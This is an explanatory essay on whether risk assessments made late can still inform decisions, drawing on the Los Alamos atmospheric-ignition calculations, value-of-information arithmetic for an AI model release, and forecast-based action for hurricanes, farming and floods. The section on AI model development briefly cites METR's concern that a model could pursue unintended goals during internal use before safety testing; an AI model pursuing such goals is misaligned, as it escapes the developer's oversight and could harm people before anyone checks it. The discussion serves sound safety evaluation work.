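# Whether risk assessments made after key decisions can still inform them

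## What counts as too late for a risk assessment

A risk assessment is an attempt to work out what harm an activity could cause, how likely that harm is and what would reduce it. Governments and companies make them for dams, drugs, chemical plants and, more recently, artificial intelligence, usually to help someone decide whether to go ahead, change the plan, wait or stop. An assessment can change that decision only while some alternative is still open, so timing matters as well as accuracy. The date on an assessment's cover can be a misleading guide to whether it came too late, as in a well-known case from the history of the atomic bomb.

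### The report on igniting the atmosphere

In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller completed a secret report, LA-602, at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the United States had designed its first nuclear weapons. The report examined whether a nuclear explosion could destroy the world by starting a fusion reaction in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, had taken place thirteen months earlier, on 16 July 1945, so going by the dates alone, the physicists seem to have assessed this risk only after taking it.

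The physics comes down to a balance of energy, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, set out. A bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, each fusion releasing up to 17.7 million electron volts (MeV). If the heated air produces energy faster than it loses it, it heats the air next to it and the burning spreads. The main loss is radiation: hot electrons give off X-rays, and because air is transparent to them, their energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated a "safety factor":

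safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

As long as the ratio of energy losses to energy production stays above one, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the paper used a deliberately pessimistic estimate based on the physical size of the nuclei. Losses still exceeded production at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the temperature rose.

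Most of this was not new in 1946. Teller had raised the worry at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) dates the meeting to July 1942. According to *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, Teller's first rough calculation left out the energy that radiation carries away, and so indicated that a bomb would ignite the light elements in the Earth's crust. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, redid the calculation that summer. In a 1991 interview that Horgan reproduces in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding ignition "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller quickly agreed. Konopinski later did a much more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

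The date of the calculation matters because one made in 1946 would have been no use for Trinity. Bethe was firm that the matter was clear before the test. Teller's account, as summarised in Time's *The Work of Many Men*, places Konopinski's proof between the founding of Los Alamos in 1943 and the bombing of Hiroshima. Both are recollections, but the official history by Hawkins and colleagues supports them, and Hawkins signed its preface in August 1946, when memories were fresh. The history places the work early in the project and reports that, at an assumed temperature of 3 MeV, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was more than a hundred times what they expected in a fission bomb. Konopinski and Teller also seem to have written an unpublished report in 1943, so LA-602 may not have been the first write-up.

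### Three dates for one assessment

The atmospheric ignition case has three dates that are easy to confuse: when the analysis was done, when the decision-makers learned of it, and when it was written up or published. The analysis began in 1942 and had convinced the physicists involved before July 1945. The surviving report dates from 1946. The public could not read it until the 1970s, in 1973 according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* and in 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke. Retellings sometimes date the report too early. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) places it about six months before Trinity.

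The date on which the deciders learned of the analysis is harder to fix, partly because there was more than one of them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had just taken charge of the bomb's design, soon knew of both the worry and Bethe's answer. He had meanwhile travelled to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton, whose Chicago laboratory was then responsible for the physics of the bomb. Most accounts put this trip in the summer of 1942, though Nautilus gives July 1943, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's story. Compton heard the warning but, by Bethe's account, never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and was still uneasy after the war.

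An assessment can also be finished in time but read too late. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how this happened to the MAUD report, a British study of how to build a bomb. Britain sent a copy to the United States, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American programme, filed it away. The American scientists saw it about five months later, after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. The MAUD report assessed feasibility, not risk, but a warning can go unread in the same way. A document's date doesn't establish when the analysis was done or whether decision-makers have read it.

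There is still an argument that the assessment was late for Trinity, and it turns on what one counts as the assessment. Compton remembered agreeing with Oppenheimer that experiments would be needed to rule out a runaway reaction. Those experiments came in the 1950s, when, as Wiescher and Langanke recount, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. By that standard the check finished years after the test. Teller gave this view some support in a letter to Enrico Fermi in October 1945, which said that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. (Teller was defending the safety of a future hydrogen bomb at the time, and had a reason to stress the contrast.)

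The theoretical assessment probably counts as in time and the experimental confirmation as too late. The calculation described in the official history assumed the highest fusion probability that theory allowed, so a measurement could only have lowered the estimated danger, as the Oak Ridge results did. But that assumption could not protect against a mistake in the theory itself. Ord cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which Los Alamos scientists wrongly treated one isotope of lithium as inert and got an explosion three times as powerful as the 5 megatons they had predicted. Ord objects that a small group did the ignition work in secret, with no outside review, and suggests that a separate team could have repeated it. About three years passed between Bethe's calculation and the Trinity test, so secrecy was a bigger obstacle to a second opinion than lack of time.

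### Commitment points, lead time and reversibility

To say that an assessment is late, one has to say what it is late for. A decision, in the sense used here, is a choice between options by someone who is able to take more than one of them. Its commitment point is the moment after which an option can no longer be taken, or only at much greater cost. Lead time is the time between an assessment becoming available and the event or decision it concerns. For a decision, the deadline is the commitment point:

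lead time = commitment point − date the assessment becomes available

An assessment is late if its lead time is negative, meaning that it was completed after the commitment point of the decision it concerns. An assessment counts as available only when it is available to the person deciding, so a calculation in a colleague's notebook gives that person no lead time.

The same piece of work can be late for one decision and early for another. Teller and others at Los Alamos were already thinking about the hydrogen bomb, a much larger weapon in which a fission explosion sets off fusion in deuterium. The United States first tested one in 1952. The table treats each explosion as the commitment point and dates each piece of work by its completion.

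| Work on atmospheric ignition | Trinity test, July 1945 | First hydrogen bomb test, 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Bethe's calculation, summer 1942 | about 3 years early | about 10 years early |
| Konopinski's calculation at Los Alamos, 1943–45 | 2 years early at most | 7 to 9 years early |
| LA-602, August 1946 | 13 months late | about 6 years early |
| Oak Ridge measurements, 1950s | at least 5 years late | close to the test or after it |

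LA-602 was useful for those later decisions. According to its abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs much larger than those then under consideration could produce the dangerous temperatures, and even then a further physical effect would stop the reaction. LA-602 also called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked an experimental basis. This was sensible with bigger explosions still to come, and according to Wiescher and Langanke the worry persisted through the later test programme.

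Many decisions are in fact a series of smaller ones. The United States made separate decisions to fund research on an atomic bomb, build factories for uranium and plutonium, found a laboratory, design the device and finally fire it. In 1942, Compton and Oppenheimer chose to continue the project while others worked out the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. As far as that risk alone was concerned, their choice was defensible, because designing a bomb does not heat the air and they could still have called off the explosion.

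In another example from the same project, a finding came after one commitment but before others. When Los Alamos opened, nobody knew how many neutrons a plutonium nucleus releases when it splits, and a plutonium bomb depended on that number being high enough. The government had already committed heavily to producing plutonium in quantity, but the laboratory still planned to measure the number in its first experiments. Hawkins and colleagues say it needed the measurements as soon as possible to confirm that the commitment had been wise. A bad result could have stopped further spending, though it could not have recovered the money already spent. The official history says the value of such early measurements lay in their "capacity to influence decisions which could not be postponed". This is close to what economists call the value of information, the expected gain from choosing after learning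 something rather than before.

Commitment points also differ in how sharp they are. The firing of a bomb is about as sharp as they come. "Much greater cost" is a vaguer threshold, and people can reasonably disagree about when an option has crossed it. In practice, an option can become unusable well before it becomes impossible. Under the wartime schedule, once there was enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb, the project counted every month of delay as a loss to the war. Calling off Trinity in the summer of 1945 would have been physically easy, but far harder to justify to the people in charge than changing course in 1942.

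Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo a step and its effects, and how difficult and expensive that would be. Stopping an activity doesn't necessarily undo what it has already done. For example, closing a factory doesn't remove the waste it has put into a river. When a step is easy to reverse, a late assessment may do little harm, since the decider can go back and choose again. Otherwise, the commitment point is a hard deadline for the assessment. If the Trinity nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, nothing anyone learned afterward would have been of any use.

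### The steps in making an AI model

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, also results from a chain of decisions. In the training run, the developer's computers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until it predicts a vast body of data well. Further training shapes how the model follows instructions and carries out tasks. The developer's own staff may start using it at this stage, which is called internal deployment. Public release, as an online service or a downloadable file, usually comes after that. At one or more points along the way, the developer or an outside group runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous things such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer system.

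Much of the effort has gone into testing before public release. METR, which carries out such evaluations, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this leaves earlier risks uncovered. Employees could misuse a powerful model inside the company, or the model could pursue unintended goals while in use there. A thief could also copy the weights during training or at any time afterwards. An evaluation that finishes the week before release may therefore be in time for the release but months late for internal deployment. METR would keep the pre-release tests, but asks developers to at least check for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well.

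For a bomb test or an AI model, then, it is more useful to ask which options remain open when an assessment arrives, and whether anyone will use them, than to ask whether it was "late". The second question is often harder to answer, even with hindsight. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that the bomb project would have stopped if the calculated chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. If that is true, someone had decided in advance what result would stop the work. But Bethe rejected the figure, saying that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities, and Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan is better evidence that the people in charge took the danger seriously. Since the calculations were reassuring, nobody can say whether a worse result would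 have stopped the test.

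## How the value of information falls once a decision is made

An assessment is useful to a decision-maker if some possible result would change their choice. The value of information measures how useful it is, so it can be used to compare an early assessment with a late one, or a rough one with a thorough one.

### The gain from choosing after the result

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, compare two ways of making a decision. The decider can choose now, taking the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Or the decider can run a test, see the result and then choose. The value of the information is the difference:

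value of information = expected payoff of choosing after the result − expected payoff of the best choice without it

In symbols, where a is an action, θ is the true state of the world, s is the result of the test and u is the payoff:

V = E[ max over a of E(u(a, θ) | s) ] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

In the left term, the decider picks the best action for each possible result before the average is taken, while in the right term the decider has to pick one action for all cases. V is never negative for someone who reasons correctly, because after seeing the result they can still do what they would have done without it. V is largest when the result reveals the true state. In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, described this case of perfect information by asking how much one should pay a clairvoyant.

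Suppose a developer must either release a new AI model or hold it back. A release is worth +10 if the model is safe and −200 if it is dangerous, and holding back is worth 0. The chance of danger is 4%. (These numbers are invented, and the units don't matter.) Without further information, a release has an expected payoff of

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 9.6 − 8 = 1.6

This is more than 0, so the developer should release. The choice would flip if the chance of danger rose above 10/210, or about 4.8%.

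A clairvoyant would let the developer release the model if it is safe and hold it back otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.96 × 10 = 9.6. Perfect information before the release is therefore worth 9.6 − 1.6 = 8. All of this gain comes from the 4% of cases in which the model is dangerous, because in the other 96% the developer would have released it anyway.

### What happens when options disappear

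Now suppose the clairvoyant arrives after the release. If nobody can undo the release or reduce the harm, the developer has only one option left. The best choice is then the same with or without the information, so the information is worth 0, however accurate it is.

Often something can still be done. If a recall would avoid half of the loss, a dangerous model costs 100 instead of 200. The expected payoff with perfect late information is then 9.6 − 0.04 × 100 = 5.6, so the information is worth 4. More generally, if a recall avoids a share r of the loss, perfect information after the release is worth

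0.04 × 200 × r = 8r

The value falls in the same way for other decisions, as long as the option the decider would have chosen without information stays open. The payoff without information then stays the same, while the payoff with information can only stay the same or fall, because the decider is choosing from a smaller set. This condition holds after a release, since releasing was already the developer's best choice. *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* gives a related upper limit: information is worth no more to a decider with restricted options than perfect information would be with full flexibility.

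Losing an option can, however, make information more valuable. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives the example of a doctor treating an injured hand, who can do nothing or put on a cast. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, any information helps the doctor choose. But if the doctor can also prescribe gentle exercises, which are a reasonable compromise at those odds, a small piece of evidence no longer changes the treatment, so it is worth nothing. Taking the exercises away would make that evidence valuable again.

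The same can happen with a release. Suppose the developer can also choose a limited release, worth +6 if the model is safe and −20 if it is dangerous. Its expected payoff is 0.96 × 6 − 0.04 × 20 = 4.96, which beats a full release, so perfect information is now worth only 9.6 − 4.96 = 4.64. If the limited release becomes impossible, the value of perfect information rises back to 8. The developer is no better off, because information is worth more only when the developer has lost its best option for acting without it.

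Whitmeyer also proves that removing options can't raise the value of information for every starting belief and every kind of evidence, unless the removed options made no difference or included every option worth choosing. When only two options are worth considering, losing either makes all information worthless. So the claim that information loses value after a commitment is safe when someone has committed to the option they already preferred. It is less safe for other ways of narrowing a choice, which fits the finding in *The Determinants of Information Value* that features of the decision setting don't consistently raise or lower the value of information.

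### A rough early test against a perfect late one

Perfect information is rarely on offer. Suppose instead that the developer can run a test before release which catches 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It is easiest to follow the arithmetic with 1,000 models, of which 40 are dangerous:

| | Test flags it | Test clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (40) | 32 | 8 |
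| Safe (960) | 96 | 864 |

Three quarters of the flagged models are safe, but the developer should still hold all of them back because a 25% chance of danger is far above the break-even point of 4.8%. The developer should release the cleared models because their chance of danger is below 1%. The total payoff is 864 × 10 − 8 × 200 = 7,040, or 7.04 per model. The test is therefore worth 7.04 − 1.6 = 5.44 per model.

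| Information | Expected payoff | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | – |
| Perfect, before release | 9.6 | 8 |
| Rough test, before release | 7.04 | 5.44 |
| Perfect, after release, recall avoids half the loss | 5.6 | 4 |
| Perfect, after release, nothing can be undone | 1.6 | 0 |

Here the rough early test beats the perfect late one, but this depends on the numbers. If the test catches a share d of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, its value is

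8d − 9.6f

provided that this is above zero. The first part is the harm it avoids and the second is the benefit lost to false alarms. Perfect late information, worth 8r, does better than the original test if a recall avoids more than 68% of the loss. With a recall that avoids half, late information wins if the early test catches fewer than 62% of dangerous models, or if it wrongly flags more than 25% of safe ones (changing one number at a time).

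The comparison also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. If the chance is 1% instead of 4%, perfect late information is worth 1 and the early test only 0.61, because the test produces about as many false alarms but there are far fewer dangerous models to catch. The two are worth the same at about 1.6%. Below about 0.6%, the early test is worth nothing, because releasing even a flagged model would be the better choice. The case for a rough early test is therefore strongest when danger is not too rare and the harm is hard to undo.

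### The value of keeping an option open

If information is worth more before a commitment than after it, that is a reason to delay commitments when information is on the way. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this idea for environmental decisions, as did the economist Claude Henry the same year. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step quasi-option value.

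The OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why information is worth more before a decision than after it, using the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows what the farmland would be worth but not what the forest is worth. A conventional cost-benefit analysis uses the forest's average value to compare clearing it now with preserving it for good. This leaves out the option of waiting to learn more before deciding. In the worked example, if the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it yields 320 in total, against 140 for clearing it later. If it turns out not to be, keeping it yields 60, against 140 for clearing it later. A government that waits can use what it learns to choose the better option, whereas one that clears the forest now can't get it back.

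The developer in the release example faces the same kind of choice. Releasing now has an expected payoff of 1.6 and never releasing has a payoff of 0, so releasing is better if those are the only options. But if perfect information will arrive next month and waiting a month doesn't reduce the payoff, waiting has an expected payoff of 9.6. The quasi-option value is 8, the same as the value of perfect information before release.

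Quasi-option value is the gain from making the decision properly, with waiting as one of the options, rather than an extra benefit to add to the value of the forest. If no one will learn anything by next year and the uncertainty will be just as great, there is nothing to gain from delay, as the OECD chapter points out. A test that flags dangerous and safe models equally often is likewise worthless, however early it comes.

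There is little evidence on how large the effect is in practice, and it is rather mixed. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but that the effect mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed only 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake, and estimated that giving up the chance to learn more before deciding made up over 75% of their average willingness to pay.

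The original argument also assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. This assumption fits a forest whose value scientists are already studying, but some information only comes from going ahead. Suppose the chance of danger is 6%, so that a release has an expected payoff of −2.6 and the developer would normally hold back. If only public use will reveal the danger, and a recall would then avoid half the loss, the expected payoff of releasing becomes 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4. The prospect of learning now favours release, but only because the release is partly reversible. If a recall avoided less than about 22% of the loss, holding back would again be better.

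### Why coming information doesn't always favour caution

Even with independent learning, expecting to learn more does not always justify more caution. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) studied how a choice made now should depend on how much information will arrive before a later choice.

Expecting more information never weakens the case for keeping an all-or-nothing, irreversible decision open. Committing now also fixes the later choice, so its expected payoff doesn't depend on what the decider learns in between. The expected payoff of keeping the choice open can rise with better information but can't fall. Epstein gets a similar result for a planner who can pave any share of a piece of farmland now, and more of it later, but can't turn roads back into farms. The more the planner will learn before the second decision, the less land the planner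 should pave at first.

The conclusion fails in Epstein's example of a person who spreads their wealth over three periods. They know the return on their savings in the first period but not in the second, and they may learn something about the second return before deciding how much to save then. Better information would let them use their savings better, which makes the future less worrying and gives them a reason to spend more today. This works against the reason to keep more in reserve until they learn more, which is that spending is irreversible.

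Which effect is larger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its appeal as they get richer. Below 1, the prospect of better information increases saving. At exactly 1 it makes no difference, and above 1 it reduces saving. For example, suppose a person has a risk aversion of 2 and cares equally about all three periods. Money they save in the first period keeps its value, and money they save in the second is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. Epstein's formulas then give a small effect, in the opposite direction from what one might expect. The person should save 71.1% of their wealth at first if they will learn nothing about the return before the second choice, and 70.3% if they will learn it by then.

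Epstein's general result depends on how the gain from doing slightly more of something now varies with what the decider might believe later. Better information spreads those later beliefs further apart. If the gain is a convex function of belief, meaning that its average over spread-out beliefs is at least as high as its value at the average belief, the decider should do more now, and if it is concave, less. If it is neither, the decider may need to do more or less.

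It is not clear how often the exceptions matter. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the cautious response is right in more cases than economists had recognised. It finds that the response fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods, as in the savings example, but holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. A release that can't be undone is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case, so the argument for waiting applies if nothing is lost by waiting. Decisions about degree, such as how many users to admit, may need a separate calculation. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) likewise found that some conclusions about option value need changing when development is a matter of degree.

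### When waiting is worth the cost

Waiting usually does cost something. The developer loses revenue, users go without a useful product, and a competitor may get there first. Raiffa and Schlaifer handle this by subtracting the expected cost of getting information from its value. The result is the expected net gain, and waiting pays when this is positive:

wait if value of information > cost of obtaining it, including delay

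Suppose each month of delay costs the developer 1. The rough test is worth 5.44, so it is worth waiting up to about five months for, and perfect information is worth waiting up to eight. But the more accurate assessment isn't necessarily the better choice. If the rough test takes one month and the perfect one takes four, their net gains are 4.44 and 4, so the developer should use the rough test.

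Sometimes delay mainly reduces the benefit of a safe release. If waiting loses a share x of the +10, the rough test gives an expected payoff of 8.64 × (1 − x) − 1.6. Testing first is then better than releasing at once unless the delay eliminates more than about 63% of the benefit.

These calculations assume that the developer will learn nothing useful after release. If perfect information will arrive after release anyway, and a recall would avoid half the loss, releasing now is worth 5.6 instead of 1.6. The early test still helps because it prevents some losses entirely, and the recall would limit the damage from the dangerous models that the test misses. With both the test and the recall, the expected payoff is 8.64 − 0.8 = 7.84. The early test is worth only 7.84 − 5.6 = 2.24, so the developer should wait for it only if the delay would reduce the payoff by less than that. A good recall system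 makes early testing less valuable.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also show that further information is never worth more than the expected loss from deciding with what one already knows. Again assuming no recall, that loss is 8 before any test. After the rough test it averages 2.56, but it depends heavily on the result. If the test clears the model, perfect information would be worth at most about 1.8 more. If the test flags the model, it could be worth 7.5, because three out of four flagged models are safe and the developer would otherwise hold them all back. A slow and expensive follow-up is therefore much easier to justify after a bad result than after a good one.

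So far the accuracy of each test has been fixed. But many forecasts improve as the event gets closer, so each extra week of delay also brings better information.

Waiting can also cause harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate change, governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they may also be unable to reverse the warming that happens while they wait for better science. Holding back a product that would prevent accidents or disease could also cause irreversible harm, so the payoff of holding back isn't really 0. The rule for waiting still works in such cases if the cost of delay includes the harm done in the meantime.

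### Deciders who don't behave like the model

The calculated value of information is an upper estimate of what it will be worth to real people, because it is calculated for a decider who understands the result, updates their beliefs correctly and then takes the best available action. If a developer releases flagged models half the time anyway, perhaps because the launch date is already public, the average value of the rough test halves from 5.44 to 2.72, even though the test is just as accurate. If the developer always releases flagged models, the test is worth nothing.

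Information can lose its value even when people make decisions cautiously. In *Valuing forecast-informed decision-making in range livestock production*, Palasti and Travis looked at ranchers on the American Great Plains, who have to make some decisions about herd size and extra feed before they know how much rain will fall. Many ranchers keep their herds small every year, which protects them in a drought but loses income in good seasons. A rancher who sticks to this policy gets no benefit from a forecast, however good. Palasti and Travis conclude that a forecast's value depends on whether people can take it in and act on it in time, and on whether they have practical options that match what it predicts.

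Information can even make things worse if people misuse it. If a test flags half of all models at random, a decider who reasons correctly would ignore it and get the usual 1.6. One who trusts it would hold back half of the models for no reason and get 0.8, so the test has a negative value for that person. Trusting a good result too much can also do harm. After the rough test clears a model, there is still almost a 1% chance that it is dangerous, and a developer who treats this as zero might stop preparing for a recall.

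The person who reports the result may also want something different from the person who decides. In *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, Green models a person who reports what they observe to someone else, whose decision affects them both. If their interests differ, the informant may not report accurately. The decider then has to balance making the best use of the report against giving the informant a reason to be honest, and better information for the informant can leave the decider worse off. A company that tests its own product and reports to a regulator is in a similar position to the informant. Once the product is on sale, the people who approved it may also have a reason to explain away a bad result, to protect their reputations.

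## Waiting for a better forecast or acting on an earlier one

Unlike the tests in the release example, forecasts of storms and floods usually improve as the event gets closer. On the US National Hurricane Center's 2007 maps of where a storm might go, the circle that should contain the storm's centre two times out of three had a radius of 326 nautical miles five days ahead, 124 two days ahead and 39 twelve hours ahead (Kim and Bickel, 2008, *Roads or Radar*). But officials typically have to decide on an evacuation two or three days before the storm arrives. If they wait for a much better forecast, they have fewer options, and those often cost more.

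### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists often study such decisions with the cost-loss model, the simplest model of whether to act on a forecast. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, explain it with the example of someone organising an event on Saturday. Cancelling in advance costs C, whatever the weather. Going ahead costs nothing if the weather is good and L if it is bad. If the chance of bad weather is p, the expected loss from going ahead is pL, so the organiser should

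cancel if p > C/L

C/L is the cost-loss ratio. If cancelling costs 40 and bad weather on the day costs 100, the organiser should cancel when the chance of bad weather is above 40%. If cancelling costs only 1, the threshold falls to 1%. The release example fits the same model if C is 10 and L is 210, both measured against a safe release.

The model assumes the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that bad weather follows 40% of the forecasts that give it a 40% chance. It also assumes the decision-maker wants the lowest average loss and has only one chance to decide.

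### Deciding now or waiting for the next forecast

Jewson and colleagues extend the model to an organiser who gets one forecast on Thursday and another on Friday. Cancelling costs C₂ on Thursday and a higher amount, C₁, on Friday. The organiser can cancel on Thursday or wait, and if they wait, they will apply the simple rule to Friday's forecast. Let q be the chance, as seen on Thursday, that Friday's forecast will make them cancel, and let b be the chance of bad weather if they go ahead. Then

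expected loss from waiting = qC₁ + (1 − q)bL

and the organiser should wait if this is less than C₂.

For example, suppose cancelling costs 20 on Thursday and 40 on Friday, bad weather on the day costs 100, and Thursday's forecast puts the chance of bad weather at 30%. (The numbers are invented.) The simple rule says to cancel on Thursday, because 30% is more than 20/100. Whether this is right depends on what Friday's forecast might be:

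| Chance of bad weather in Friday's forecast | Expected loss from waiting | Best choice on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (one time in four) or 10% (three times in four) | 17.5 | Wait |
| 50% or 10%, equally likely | 25 | Cancel |
| 30% again | 30 | Cancel |

The average chance of bad weather is 30% in every row, so Thursday's forecast alone isn't enough to decide whether to cancel that day or wait. The organiser also needs to know how much the forecast is likely to change by Friday, and how much more cancelling will cost by then. If cancelling costs the same on both days, the organiser has no reason to cancel on Thursday.

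Past forecast errors can show how much the forecast is likely to change. For well-calibrated forecasts with normally distributed errors, Jewson and colleagues show that

variance of the change = variance of Thursday's error − variance of Friday's error

If temperature forecasts have a typical error of 3°C on Thursday and 2°C on Friday, the forecast will typically move by √(9 − 4), or about 2.2°C, between the two days. In tests on simulated forecasts, the method never did worse than the simpler strategies. It also did better overall on real temperature forecasts, although the best of the simpler strategies beat it for some costs and losses.

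### What six hours are worth before a hurricane

*A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) had already applied this kind of reasoning to hurricanes. Its model compares a decision-maker who plans for later forecasts with one who applies the simple cost-loss rule to each forecast separately. In examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, planning for later forecasts reduced expected costs by up to 8%, a modest saving that required no improvement in the forecasts themselves.

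The benefit of waiting also depends on location. Regnier and Harr's *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation* describes two officials who each face a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds in 36 hours. Miami's forecast is unlikely to improve much over the next 12 hours, so it may make sense for the official there to order an evacuation at once. Norfolk's forecast should improve a great deal within 6 to 12 hours, so waiting may be better, especially if the city could speed up a late evacuation.

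Preparation often takes so long that there is little time to wait for a better forecast. Regnier's *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008) estimates that, with typical evacuation times, officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before an Atlantic hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90%.

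Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, examines how much would change if officials could decide later. Using the National Hurricane Center's forecasts from the 2014–2018 seasons, Regnier measures false alarms, missed storms and the expected annual cost of preparations and damage for someone who has to decide a given number of hours ahead. For officials in some regions who need 48 to 72 hours, each six hours they cut from that lead time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

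Regnier and Harr had earlier found little benefit from shortening preparations that take more than about 40 hours. However, their storm model was based only on historical tracks, and they describe its skill as very low. The 2020 figure comes from the centre's actual forecasts, so it is probably the better guide.

Shortening preparations can therefore reduce the uncertainty in a decision, just as improving the forecast can. In the 2007 figures, the uncertainty circle had a radius of 179 nautical miles at 72 hours and 124 at 48 hours. A city that cuts its evacuation time from 72 hours to 48 can decide with a radius about 31% smaller. A city that still needs 72 hours would get the same benefit only if forecasters reduced the 72-hour radius by 31%. Regnier's 2008 model suggests that cutting decision times from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres could save hundreds of millions of dollars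 a year in evacuation costs.

That figure covers only the benefit and leaves out the cost of a faster evacuation, which may need new roads. A better forecast also helps every city on the coast, while a new road mainly helps one. Kim and Bickel expect a mix of the two investments to work best, because the gains from each shrink as spending on it rises.

### An early forecast for a corn farmer

Mjelde, Sonka and colleagues (1986), in *Integration of Dynamic Programming and Simulation Models To Value Lead Time*, calculated what earlier forecasts are worth to an Illinois corn farmer. Their model divides the year into eight stages, from the autumn before planting to the late harvest. One of the farmer's main decisions is how much nitrogen fertiliser to apply in early spring, and the best amount depends on early summer weather. Without a forecast, the farmer applies 267 pounds an acre, which is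 also the right amount for a good summer. The table shows what changes if a perfect forecast arrives by early spring, and how much more it is worth then than in late spring.

| Early-summer weather | Chance | Best amount of nitrogen, pounds per acre | Gain from the earlier forecast, per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 in 14 | 267 | $0.00 |
| Fair | 3 in 14 | 150 | $2.55 |
| Poor | 5 in 14 | 50 | $6.95 |

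On average, a forecast in early spring is worth about $3 an acre more than one in late spring, because by late spring the farmer has already applied the nitrogen. Getting the forecast in the autumn instead of early spring adds only another 4 cents an acre, since the farmer applies no nitrogen in the autumn anyway. Most of the value of lead time therefore comes from getting the forecast before the farmer applies the nitrogen. Still, $3 is about 1% of the farmer's net return of $266 an acre.

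Those forecasts were all perfect, so an earlier one had no disadvantage. In *Valuing forecast characteristics in a dynamic agricultural production system* (Mjelde, Sonka and colleagues, 1988), the same researchers used a model of Illinois corn production to study the trade-off between accuracy and lead time. They found that a less accurate forecast received earlier may be worth more than a more accurate one received later. A farmer can't take back nitrogen already applied, however accurate a later forecast is. But the earlier forecast isn't always worth more, and a forecast's value also depends on economic conditions.

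### Time, cost and forecast quality in floods

A late start on flood preparations may still do some good, because the work can be partly finished when the water arrives. In *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods*, Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues (2019) included this in a calculation of when to start. They combined forecasts from 2008 to 2015 for a stretch of the Victoria Nile in Uganda with a hypothetical area that workers protect with a ring of sandbags. The workers start when the forecast chance of a flood passes a set threshold. They have a fixed budget and can place a limited number of bags a day, and a bigger flood needs a higher wall. If they run out of time or money, they protect a smaller area.

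The forecasts were generally better at short range, but the best time to start acting was four or five days before a small flood, seven days before a medium one and ten days before a large one. For large floods, however, the budget never covered more than 30% of the area, and acting on the forecast often cost more than it saved.

Bischiniotis and colleagues then changed the limits on work speed and money. If the workers could place any number of bags in a day, starting one day ahead was best for every size of flood. If they had unlimited money but worked no faster, starting one day ahead became the worst choice, even though the forecast was most accurate then. As with hurricanes, faster preparation would let people use a more accurate forecast.

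They also tested acting in two stages. A forecast 14 days ahead could trigger training for volunteers, which would make any later sandbagging faster and cheaper. For medium floods, adding the training stage moved the best time to start sandbagging from seven days ahead to six. An unreliable early forecast can therefore be useful if it prompts a cheap step that lets people wait longer before taking an expensive one.

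The comparison somewhat favors the two-stage plan, because it sets the best of nine threshold combinations against a single threshold for the one-stage plan. But at short lead times, for small and medium floods, even the worst combination sometimes did better than acting once. The exact numbers of days are less reliable, because the record contained only 12 to 21 floods of each size, and the "floods" were periods when the model's own estimate of the river's flow was high.

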